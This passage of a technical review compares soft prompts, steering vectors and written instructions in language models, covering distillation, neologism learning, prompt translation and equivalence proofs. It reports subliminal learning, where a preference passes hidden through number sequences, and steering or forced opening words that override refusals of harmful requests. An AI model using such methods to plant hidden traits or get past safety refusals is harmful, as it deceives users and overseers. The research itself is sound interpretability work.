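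Ordinary training has a similar result. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, started their soft prompts from vocabulary tokens. Across six models, 84 to 100 percent of the trained vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from those tokens, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors usually have a similarity close to 0, so even 0.25 can be the highest in the vocabulary.

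These results rule out one way of decoding a soft prompt. The vectors could still have content that a better method would recover.

### Distilling trained experts into 256 vectors

Zhang and colleagues used soft prompts to copy the effects of reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. They took pairs of public models, a "student" from before this stage and a "teacher" from after it. The teacher answered questions, and an automatic checker kept the correct answers. They then fitted a soft prompt of 256 vectors that made these answers as likely as possible for the frozen student. They measured success as

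recovery = (prompted student − student) / (teacher − student)

where each term is a score on the task. A recovery of 100 percent means that the prompt gives the student everything the teacher gained.

They did this for 23 combinations of model and task. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and multi-step computer work, and the models had 7 to 35 billion weights. Recovery was at least 90 percent in 22 of the 23, and the prompted student equalled or beat the teacher in 15. On a test of fixing real software bugs, for example, a student scored 24.9 percent alone and 45.7 percent with the prompt, while its teacher scored 44.1 percent. The lowest recovery, 88 percent, came from a programming model whose RL training data were not public, so Zhang and colleagues had to use other questions.

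Some of these percentages are less impressive than they look. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues reported the version of the prompt that scored best on the test itself, which inflates the scores. The percentage recovered is also unstable when the gap between teacher and student is small. The highest figure, 200 percent, comes from a teacher that led its student by 2.6 points on an 89-task test, or about two tasks. One student in the bug-fixing tests also received the teacher's predictions of where the bugs were. The large gains are more convincing, such as the rise from 76.5 to 89.7 percent in mathematics for a student whose teacher scored 90.2.

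Much smaller prompts also worked on a mathematics model, where 2 vectors recovered 51 percent of the gain, 8 recovered 74 percent and 32 recovered 90 percent. If so few vectors can recover most of the gain from RL, the student probably already had most of the necessary abilities, and RL mainly changed how it used them. This fits earlier experiments by Petrov and colleagues, in which prefixes could select familiar skills but failed to teach a new one.

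Soft prompts also combine somewhat like instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained separate prompts for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, then placed all four in a row in front of the input. The student's average score rose from 50.4 to 67.8, about the same as retraining its weights on all four teachers together. Reversing the order of the prompts changed the average by only 0.1 points. But half of the training examples had unrelated text in front of the vectors, to prepare them for use after other prompts. The prompts also sometimes interfered with one another. For example, adding the programming prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6.

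This is weak evidence that the prompts contain messages. Zhang and colleagues also merged LoRA adapters trained on the same data, and the merged adapters averaged 66.2, even though a change to the weights is not a message.

### Comparing the vectors with written instructions

Zhang and colleagues studied the mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B to find out what it had learned. They collected answers to 100 competition problems, gave each model the same answers, and compared the models' predictions for every next token.

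They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token w the probability T(w) and another model A gives it A(w), then

D(T‖A) = Σ_w T(w) log(T(w) / A(w))

This is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The share of the gap that an intervention closes is 1 − D(T‖A) / D(T‖S), where S is the student without a prompt.

Suppose that after an intermediate result the teacher continues with "But" 60 percent of the time and "So" 40 percent. The student's probabilities are 20 and 80 percent, which gives a divergence of 0.38. If a prompt changes them to 50 and 50, the divergence falls to 0.02, and the prompt has closed about 95 percent of the gap.

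The actual soft prompt lowered the average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8 percent of the gap. The result was nearly the same on answers the student had written. The prompt most often raised the probability of "But", "Check" and question marks, and lowered that of "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The student had tended to state a result and move on, but with the prompt it first questioned or checked the result, as the teacher did.

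"Check your work" seems a fair summary of this behavior, so Zhang and colleagues tried written instructions to that effect. Telling the student not to conclude too quickly and to check each intermediate result closed 2.1 percent of the gap. A longer version that added a second method and attention to special cases closed 1.6 percent. A neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1 percent, and raising the model's "reasoning effort" setting from medium to high closed none.

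Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. The large difference between 86.8 and 2.1 percent is not enough to establish this, because they fitted the soft prompt to the teacher's answers, while a person wrote the instructions without fitting them to anything. A fairer comparison would include text fitted by a search to the same answers.

The measure is also limited because the divergence might barely fall if an instruction made the student check its work more often but in different words from the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the instructions improved the student's scores on the problems.

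Before training, the soft prompt consisted of randomly chosen vocabulary tokens, which closed 2 percent of the gap. The best written instruction did about as well. The student may respond very little to text in that position, in which case the experiment is more informative about this student than about what words can express. An instruction with an obvious effect, such as answering in German, would have been a useful control.

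Even so, a short instruction probably could not have matched the vectors, because it doesn't specify how often to check, at which steps or in what words. The soft prompt's 737,280 numbers can encode a great deal of this detail.

### Which tokens attend to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues next tested how the same prompt reaches the answer. Tokens of the answer can attend to the prompt directly. The tokens of the question can also attend to it, and the answer can then attend to the question. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by masking attention, and measured how much of the prompt's improvement in KL divergence remained:

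| Tokens that could attend to the soft prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Answer tokens only | 80% |
| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

The first two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the routes partly duplicate each other. Still, most of the effect came from answer tokens attending directly to the prompt, mainly in early layers. The last row is consistent with a soft prompt acting as context, since the prompt did almost nothing when no token could attend to it.

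Another test by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether the prompt acts like a constant steering vector. They let only the answer tokens attend to the prompt, then replaced what each token received from it at layer 5 with the average over all answer tokens, so that every token received the same vector from the prompt at that layer. The improvement fell from 80 to 28 percent, so most of the prompt's effect depended on its contribution varying across tokens. Petrov and colleagues had found that attention to the prefixes they examined was nearly constant, so prompts may differ in this.

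The averaging test is good evidence that one constant vector at layer 5 cannot replace this prompt. But it does not show that the prompt contains a message, because a prompt with many positions can supply different information to different tokens even if no one could describe that information. The masking tests are also inconclusive on this point, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat them with a written instruction. The answer tokens might attend to an effective instruction in the same way.

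All these results on mechanism come from one soft prompt, and the masking tests used 60 answers. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call the finer comparisons between routes tentative.

### Soft prompts, instructions and examples inside the model

Kirsanov and colleagues compared soft prompts with written ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, they trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors to classify sentences by emotion, topic or intent. The models classified more accurately with soft prompts than with written examples, and the length of the soft prompt made no significant difference. The researchers then measured how well the categories separated at each layer, as they had done for written prompts.

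At the sentence's own tokens, soft prompts did not produce the early improvement that written examples do, which peaks around layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers. They changed the activations at those tokens mainly in later layers. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, soft prompts improved separation more than an instruction did but less than examples did. This improvement began at a later layer than with either kind of written prompt.

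A soft prompt trained for emotion also made the sentences' topics and intents harder to separate, more so than written examples did.

Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts work through fundamentally different mechanisms from both kinds of written prompt, instructions and examples. Their measurements only partly support this. Soft prompts and instructions both left the sentence's representations in the early and middle layers nearly unchanged, but examples did not. The loss of unrelated information might also come from fitting, because training rewarded the soft prompt only for classifying emotion and nothing kept it from damaging the model's representation of topic. Comparing the soft prompt with a fitted hard prompt would show whether this damage comes from using free vectors or from optimizing for a single task.

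The experiments covered only classification, mostly of artificial sentences, and used models without instruction training. Their results match Zhang and colleagues' finding that a soft prompt does not act mainly by changing how the model first processes the input. The results differ on depth, since answer tokens drew on the mathematics prompt mostly in early layers. But the two studies measured different things, and information that enters in early layers might not affect how well the categories separate until much later layers.

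### New words that a model can describe

The strongest evidence that fitted vectors can have content comes from prompting models to describe the vectors. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word at a time to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT. They put the word into an ordinary request, "Give me a ___ answer", and trained only its embedding, on 2,100 examples of a target behavior such as flattery or very short answers. The trained embedding is a one-vector soft prompt inside a written sentence.

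They then asked the model what the new word meant. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the model described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The training data contained only examples of the behavior, with no descriptions of it.

A model can invent a plausible description, so Hewitt and colleagues checked each one by putting it in place of the new word, which they call plug-in evaluation. They used two kinds of description. One was a single synonym suggested by the model. The other was a longer text, which a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed from Gemma's answers to 12 questions about the word. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each closed between Gemma's usual behavior and the training examples:

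| Trained behavior | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, the long descriptions kept about nine tenths of the new words' effect, so for these behaviors at least, text could reproduce most of what the vector did.

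The method may explain some of the long descriptions' success. Each question also asked Gemma for an answer of the trained kind, so its replies could display the behavior as well as describe it, and Gemini could have summarized the behavior displayed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word "like". To reduce the problem, they also gave Gemini the answers that Gemma produced without the new word.

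The synonyms are harder to interpret. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training evidently left much of the starting word's meaning in place. Asking for an "accurate" answer already closed 27 percent of the gap, so a synonym can score fairly well even if it reflects nothing the vector learned.

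Some words worked even though people would not expect them to. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a vector trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. By the standards of Patel and colleagues, "lack" is fairly faithful but not scrutable. Part of a vector's content can therefore pass through text to another model even when a person would not understand that text as an instruction.

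### Training a translator

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) fitted a soft prompt of 20 vectors to each of several hundred language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a separate copy of the model to take in a soft prompt and produce the written instructions for its task.

They tested the translations by giving them to the original model as prompts for tasks that the translator had not seen in training. For each task, they sampled ten translations, picked the one that did best on training examples, and scored it on new examples with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an output overlaps with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts a soft prompt's activations into a request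 for a description, reached 13 percent.

The translations matched or beat a generic prompt on 84 percent of the tasks, so most contained some useful information. But some were confidently wrong: for a prompt trained to rate film reviews on a five-step scale, the translator described the task as sorting messages into invitations, requests to share a post, and other information.

The loss of two thirds of the score is not clear evidence against a message. Poor translation explains only part of the loss. The translations scored close to the tasks' original written instructions, and matched or beat them on a quarter of the tasks, so even a correct statement of the task scored far below the soft prompt. Some of the difference may come from format. ROUGE-L penalizes a correct answer inside a long sentence if the expected output is one word, and training on examples would teach the soft prompt to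 produce only that word.

Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to state the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because its training descriptions covered only the task. Unlike Gemma in the neologism experiments, the translator was also trained to produce such descriptions. Its success shows that the vectors contain information about the task, but not that the frozen model uses this information as it would use an instruction.

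A description can also work for reasons that have little to do with the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested for this with soft prompts of one to three vectors, trained to help a vision-language model find objects in specialized images such as aerial photographs. With the vectors in place, the model described the objects in each training image. It then condensed these descriptions into one instruction. Tested without the vectors, the instructions performed as well as those from a dedicated prompt search. But descriptions of the training images can be useful by themselves, so a good score doesn't prove that the vectors contained a message. To isolate the vectors' contribution, the researchers also ran the whole procedure without the soft prompt.

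### Recovering an instruction that someone wrote

A description is easier to judge when the right answer is known. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) knew the answer because they started from a written prompt. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, or one of three other animals, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers show no obvious sign of the animal, but training another model on them can pass on the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning.

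Hu and colleagues fitted a soft prompt of 128 vectors to 10,000 of these number sequences. They placed it where the system prompt normally goes and asked the same frozen model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gave a generic reply such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they built up a description one sentence at a time. At each step they generated 64 candidates and kept the four that made the number sequences most likely when used as prompts.

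In 18 of 20 runs, the final text named the correct animal. One text for the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When Hu and colleagues used the recovered texts as prompts, the model named the target animal as its favorite 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent with the original prompt and 4 percent with no prompt.

The selection step probably did not find the animal by itself, although it used the number sequences as well as the soft prompt. Seven methods that searched for text without a soft prompt never named the animal in 20 runs each. Picking the best of many complete descriptions, with no sentence-by-sentence search, also succeeded in 18 of 20. The soft prompt must have captured the preference in a form that the frozen model could express, even though its training data consisted only of numbers.

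Text can match a teacher's predictions without conveying its instruction, though. One search method produced gibberish strings that closed about 63 percent of the gap in fit between no prompt and the original prompt, compared with about 76 percent for the recovered descriptions. Yet with the gibberish, the model named the target animal only 9 percent of the time. This is another reason to be cautious about using KL divergence to decide whether a prompt has a message.

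The descriptions became much less reliable when Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of a written prompt. The recovered texts named the animal less often and were less fluent. In roughly a third of these runs, the search found a text that named the animal but discarded it because a more generic text fitted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a text prompt can't capture everything a change inside the model does. The descriptions can also include invented details, such as a discussion of carbohydrates in a text recovered from data selected to encourage flattery.

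These studies may disagree because they used two different kinds of teacher. Hewitt and colleagues also produced their training examples by giving a model written requests, such as to flatter the user. In both cases, the behavior began as a sentence, so there was a sentence to recover. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the original prompt fits better than any other text. Their proof extends the result of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts lead to different activations. The mathematics teacher in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues learned its habits from rewards, and there may be no sentence that describes them equally well.

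Whether a soft prompt has a message that can be put into words therefore probably depends on the behavior it was fitted to. The mathematics prompt would be a good test case. Zhang and colleagues wrote their three instructions by hand and did not ask the student to describe the vectors. If the method of Hu and colleagues produced a text that closed half of the gap to the teacher, that would show that "check your work" failed because of its wording. If the best text still closed only a few percent of the gap, there would be a much stronger case that the prompt is not a message.

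## Whether steering and prompting can reproduce each other's effects

A written description can sometimes replace a fitted vector. A broader question is whether steering can reproduce the effects of a prompt, and whether a prompt can reproduce the effects of steering. Either one might match the model's activations or only its behavior, which is much easier to match. Most of the research tries to imitate prompts with steering, because a prompt's effect on each token is easy to record.

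### Recording a prompt's effect on each token

Suppose an instruction to flatter the user comes before a question, and the model writes a flattering reply. Heyman and Vandeputte then run the question and the same reply through the model without the instruction. At each token i of the reply, they subtract the second activation from the first:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

For any prompt, adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation gives exactly the prompted activation, by definition. The useful question is therefore whether something simpler can replace the list of Δᵢ vectors.

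Even the full list at one layer does not reproduce the whole prompted run, because the reply's tokens keep attending to the instruction in later layers. An exact copy needs a list for every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore measure both the total effect up to a layer and the local effect that one layer adds.

Two assumptions would reduce the list at a given layer to one constant steering vector:

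1. Every Δᵢ lies along the same direction z, so Δᵢ = cᵢz.
2. Every Δᵢ has the same length.

If no Δᵢ points backward along z, the two assumptions together imply that every token receives the same added vector, as in the ordinary steering formula h + αv.

The second assumption is false. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of Δᵢ varied sharply within a single flattering reply, and other traits and models showed the same pattern. The instruction had a large effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn toward or away from flattery, but hardly any effect at many other tokens. Layers where the instruction affected many tokens also alternated with layers where it added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

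These measurements also help explain where steering works best. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, a single steering vector worked best at the last layer where the prompt had a large local effect, or at the layer after it. Most of the prompt's local effects have occurred by that depth, so less remains for a single vector to reproduce.

### A steering vector with a learned strength for each token

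Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first assumption and replace the second with a weaker one, that a token's own activation determines how strongly the prompt affects it. Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) model changes the activation at each token as follows:

h becomes h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Training sets the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while α still adjusts the overall strength. If w·h + b is 3 for a token at the start of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle, the intervention adds 3αz to the first and nothing to the second.

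The formula resembles an attention score, with w in the role of the instruction's key. But the attention share λ also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, which w·h + b leaves out.

To train a PSR model, Heyman and Vandeputte generate replies with the instruction and keep those that are coherent and show the intended trait. They then fit the model either by minimizing the squared distance to the prompted activations or by maximizing the likelihood of the replies. Because the training data contain only replies for which the prompt worked, the PSR model can outperform the prompt.

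They tested three personas: evil, flattering and prone to making things up. The table gives each method's average trait score out of 100, with its strength set so that its replies are about as coherent as the prompted ones. All the steering methods except difference in means were fitted to prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
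| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At a single layer, varying the steering strength by token added 9 to 25 points. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that averaging a soft prompt's contribution over tokens at one layer removed most of its effect. But with steering at every layer, constant vectors did about as well as PSR, so varying the strength by token matters less than the single-layer results suggest. Heyman and Vandeputte think that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

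They also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's internal effect:

error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 0 is a perfect copy, and an error of 1 is no better than not intervening. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted, but below 1 in later layers. From layer 10 on, PSR applied at all layers had a smaller error than a second instruction that asked for the same trait in different words.

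The PSR model has an advantage in that comparison because its training replies came from five wordings of the instruction, so it probably learned something close to their average effect. If each wording differs from the average by an independent deviation of length σ, the average is σ away from each wording, while two wordings are about 1.4σ apart. A model that had learned only the average would therefore have an error about 30 percent smaller than that of a reworded instruction.

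### Where prompts keep an advantage

PSR was less successful on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of formatting instruction, and the table shows the percentage of instructions each model followed. Without an instruction or steering, the models satisfied 7 to 12 percent of them by chance.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
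|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| PSR, all layers, fitted to replies | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| PSR, all layers, fitted to activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Constant vector, all layers, fitted to replies | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |

Fitting to activations worked less well than fitting to replies. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that the first assumption is false for those types. A formatting instruction may have to push one token toward a heading and another toward a list item, and a single direction per layer cannot do both.

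Part of the prompt's lead comes from five of the 12 types, which include a detail that changes from case to case, such as the number of sections. A PSR model trained for "multiple sections" has no way to receive that number. Without these five types, PSR in all layers beat the written instruction on three of the four models. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer to PSR but leaves out an advantage of text, since a user can change "two" to "three" without any training. Heyman and Vandeputte note that their method covers single instructions and cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

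Adding a single-layer PSR model to the written instruction worked better than the instruction alone. With both, the four models followed between 83 and 93 percent of the instructions, though their replies were somewhat less coherent in most cases.

On AxBench, a benchmark that covers 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models, PSR in all layers scored 0.871 and 1.120 out of 2, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gains came from replies that expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the replies were also less relevant to the question. These scores are weaker evidence that steering can copy a prompt, because a stronger model wrote the training replies, and PSR may have learned to produce text that the Gemma models would not have written from the instruction.

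### Shifting one token to replace another

PSR models imitate a prompt's effects on the tokens that attend to it. Zhu and Zhu instead steer a token that other tokens attend to, and their single-head theorem gives the conditions under which this has exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token.

Let sₙ and vₙ be the score (before normalization) and the value of the last input token, and sₚ and vₚ those of a prompt token placed after it. In the sums that give the head's output, the two tokens contribute sₙvₙ + sₚvₚ to the numerator and sₙ + sₚ to the denominator. A single token makes the same contribution if its score and value are

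s′ = sₙ + sₚ

v′ = (sₙvₙ + sₚvₚ) / (sₙ + sₚ)

Zhu and Zhu obtain both by adding this vector to the last input token's activation:

r = [sₚ / (sₙ + sₚ)] (hₚ − hₙ) + cz

The first part sets the value. The second part corrects the score without changing the value, so z must be a direction that the value matrix maps to zero but that changes the key's match with the query:

W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

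This condition is easy to meet in a large model. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head's value vectors have 128, the value matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. A suitable z exists as long as at least one of these directions changes the attention score for this query.

For example, suppose the last input token has score 3 and value (1, 0), and the prompt token has score 1 and value (0, 1). The remaining tokens have a total score of 6 and values of zero. With the prompt token present, the output is (3, 1)/10, or (0.3, 0.1). Without the prompt token, steering gives the last input token a score of 4 and a value of (0.75, 0.25), and the output is again (0.3, 0.1).

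Now suppose a later token has a different query, under which the input token scores 1 and the prompt token scores 3. The prompted output becomes (0.1, 0.3). The steered token's value remains (0.75, 0.25), and if the shift still multiplies its score by 4/3, the output is about (0.14, 0.05). The steered token combines the input and prompt values in the same proportions for every query, whereas those proportions can vary with the query when the tokens are separate.

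### Why the match weakens

The match still holds for any query that leaves unchanged both the ratio of the two original scores and the factor by which steering multiplies the input token's score. Each of these depends on one direction in the space of queries, so in a head with 128-dimensional queries, changes along the other 126 directions don't affect the match.

Each additional prompt token can add another direction that breaks the match. With m prompt tokens and the same vector r added at k positions, there can be up to m + k such directions. Imitating a 100-token instruction by steering one position could use up 101 of the 128 directions, and a somewhat longer instruction could use up all of them. Steering more positions doesn't help, because each new position has its own key but receives the same r.

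A layer also has many heads, and all of them receive the same shifted activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has a shift that works for it, but no single shift works for both. Each activation has two numbers. The first head uses the first number as its value and the second to set its attention score, and the second head does the reverse. The added prompt token makes both heads return −0.42. Lowering either number lowers one head's value but also reduces the other head's attention to the token, so a shift that treats both heads equally can lower their outputs only to −0.28. Zhu and Zhu also give an example in which such mismatches cancel when the layer combines its heads.

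The theorem also assumes that the query and the other tokens' activations are the same with the prompt as with steering. This is true in the first layer, where they come directly from the embeddings. After that, any mismatch in one layer changes the inputs to the next. Zhu and Zhu suggest that a different vector at each layer might maintain the match, but do not prove it. Their proof also omits normalization and position encoding.

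Both were present in their measurements on OLMo 3 7B. The error was very small for queries within the matching family, and it generally increased with more steered tokens and with longer prompts.

### Steering only the start of a reply

A written prompt enters once and affects later tokens through the cache, while steering usually adds its vector again at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could also work when applied only briefly. Prefix Steering adds a difference-in-means vector only at the last prompt token and sometimes at the first few generated tokens. Despite its name, it adds no prefix vectors.

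The experiments used two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, being polite, giving the answer to a mathematics problem in a LaTeX box, and giving it in plain text. Zhu and Zhu also measured how much accuracy the steered models lost on general knowledge or mathematics questions. They chose the layer and strength that gave the most control over behavior while keeping at least 80 percent of the original accuracy on a small tuning set.

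Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Steering one token usually preserved more accuracy than steering five but gave less control. Full steering still gave more control in some cases. Written instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction had to counteract that tendency.

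A stronger push at one position can partly replace weaker pushes at many. If the program would add λ′r at several positions, the equivalent strength at position j alone is approximately

β = λ′ · (total attention to the steered positions) / (attention to position j)

If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, matching the attention output of steering both requires four times the strength when steering only the first, and a third more when steering only the second. The formula is exact if r doesn't change the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tested. Matching the output of full steering isn't always desirable, though, because it may also reproduce the damage that full steering does to accuracy.

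These results make steering look more like prompting in one respect, because a brief intervention can affect a format that appears only after a long stretch of reasoning. They do not test the matching theorem, because the vectors were computed as differences in means and not built to match a prompt. In a separate check on OLMo 3 7B, vectors fitted to match a safety prompt pointed partly in the same direction as the difference-in-means vector.

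The experiments also don't show how the effect lasts. Later tokens can attend both to the steered activation in the cache and to the words steering has already produced. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and a refusal followed. That word may have been enough, since Mishra and colleagues found that forcing the opening word "Here" could produce compliance almost as often as steering did. A test could keep the first few steered words, recompute the cache without steering, and let the model continue. If the behavior persisted, the words alone would be enough to sustain it.

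### Fitting a prompt to steered replies

There is less evidence on whether prompts can imitate steering. In a preliminary trial, Mishra and colleagues tried to make a small Llama model reproduce its steered replies without steering. They put vectors in front of a query, trained them on that query alone, and tried every length from 1 to 15. They call the method prefix tuning, but the vectors were probably soft prompts, because they also replaced the vectors with the nearest vocabulary tokens, which only makes sense for vectors at the input.

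None of the soft prompts reproduced the steered replies. In the one example given, the steered reply was a sentence introducing a short Python program. With the best soft prompt, which had four vectors, the model began in the middle of a line of networking code. When the nearest real tokens replaced those vectors, the model refused, as it would have with no prefix. The soft prompt had apparently moved the model away from refusing and toward code.

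This is weak evidence that no soft prompt could do it. Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, and a different starting point, learning rate or number of steps might find a better one. The soft prompt also had only fifteen vectors, whereas Lester and colleagues used 100 by default. Reproducing a long reply word for word is also a hard test, because one different early token can change everything after it.

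Another result from Mishra and colleagues suggests that suitable soft prompts exist. When they put a steered reply in the prompt and told the model to copy it, the model did so verbatim, although its activations still differed from the steered ones. A soft prompt that replaced the whole input, if long enough, could use the same embeddings as that prompt and so produce the same text. But it would reproduce only that one reply, while a steering vector also works on new queries.

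Written instructions can fail at the same task. Mishra and colleagues used GEPA, which improves a prompt over repeated attempts, to look for text that would produce the steered reply. The resulting prompt contained the reply's opening and an instruction to continue from there, but the model refused.

Akar had much more success using text found by search to reproduce a simpler behavior, replying in German. Strings fitted to steered activations succeeded on 87 percent of prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 97 percent on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with only 37 and 83 percent for strings fitted to make the reply begin with a fixed German sentence. A soft prompt fitted to steered activations might likewise do better than one fitted to a steered reply.

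A closer match to the activations doesn't always mean a closer match in behavior. In another experiment, Akar had a larger model rewrite the searched string as readable text halfway through the search, then continued the search from the rewritten version. On 30 new prompts, the success rate for Gemma-2-2B rose from 73 to 97 percent, but the final distance from the steered activations was about the same as without the rewrite.

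### What universal approximation requires

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a trained prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. For functions from sequences to sequences, they need a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length. They also bound how long the prefix must be for a given precision. Because a steered model computes a function from inputs to outputs, these results might seem to imply that some prefix could always imitate it.

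A small example shows how a prefix can hold a function. Suppose a head must turn a number x into f(x). Pick some points bⱼ, and give the head one prefix position for each, with

query = (x, 1)

keyⱼ = (2γbⱼ, −γbⱼ²)

valueⱼ = f(bⱼ)

where γ is a positive number. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score is 2γxbⱼ − γbⱼ², which equals −γ(x − bⱼ)² plus a term that is the same for every j. That term cancels in the softmax, so the head gives the most weight to the points nearest x. It works as a table of stored answers with smoothing between entries. With points at 0, 0.5 and 1, stored values of 0, 1 and 0, and γ = 20, the output at x = 0.5 is about 0.99. More points and a larger γ make the approximation more accurate.

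The example assumes that the query preserves x exactly, that no input token competes for attention, and that the program can set keys and values independently. An ordinary language model guarantees none of these, and in a soft prompt the same vector has to produce both the key and the value. The table also grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. With ten points along each dimension, a one-dimensional input needs 10 entries and a six-dimensional input needs a million.

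The theorem establishes that some transformers can compute any such function with the right prefix. Imitating steering, however, requires a prefix for one particular model, whose weights came from training on text. The sorting and counting failures that Petrov and colleagues found earlier show that a given transformer can lack this flexibility. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function with the right written prompt, but it does not prove that existing language models can. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends this line of work to transformers with random weights, which also differ from trained language models.

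### Counting unknowns and equations

Matching steered activations with a soft prompt is hard, probably because the prompt has too few adjustable numbers. A soft prompt of k vectors has k·d of them, while matching the activations at n steered positions in one layer means satisfying n·d equations. With 4 vectors and 50 positions, there are 12.5 times as many equations as unknowns, so an exact solution would normally not exist. If the same soft prompt has to work for 100 queries of that length, there are 5,000·d equations.

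This count is only a heuristic. The equations are nonlinear, so having enough unknowns does not guarantee a solution. The equations are also related, because a single vector v produced all the steered activations. A short soft prompt might therefore satisfy more of them than the count suggests.

Even matching one layer would not be enough, because the layers above the steered layer would still attend to the soft prompt's cached positions, which the steered model does not have. The soft prompt would have to produce the right change up to the steered layer and then have no further effect. This is very unlikely, because Li and colleagues proved that a prefix cannot leave an attention head unchanged for every input.

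We can infer little about behavior from the count, because matching a behavior imposes far fewer constraints than matching an activation. Many different activations lead to a German reply, and Akar's strings needed to produce only one of them for each prompt.

### Exact, approximate and untested equivalences

| Equivalence | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a prompt's recorded differences reproduces the prompted run | Exact | A separate vector for every token and layer, recorded by running the prompt |
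| A soft prompt equals steering on placeholder tokens | Exact | The same number of extra positions, with a separate vector for each |
| A shifted token equals an added prompt token | Exact within one head | One query or a family of related ones, with all other activations fixed |
| Learned steering imitates a written instruction | Approximate | Works well for personas, less well for detailed formats |
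| Searched text imitates a steering vector | Approximate, in behavior | Shown for replying in German |
| A prefix imitates any continuous function | Approximate, to any chosen precision | Only in suitable transformers |
| Layer-specific shifts reproduce a prompt through a whole model | Unproved | Zhu and Zhu suggest it but do not test it |
| One soft prompt imitates a steering vector on new queries | Largely untested | Mishra and colleagues fitted each soft prompt to a single query |

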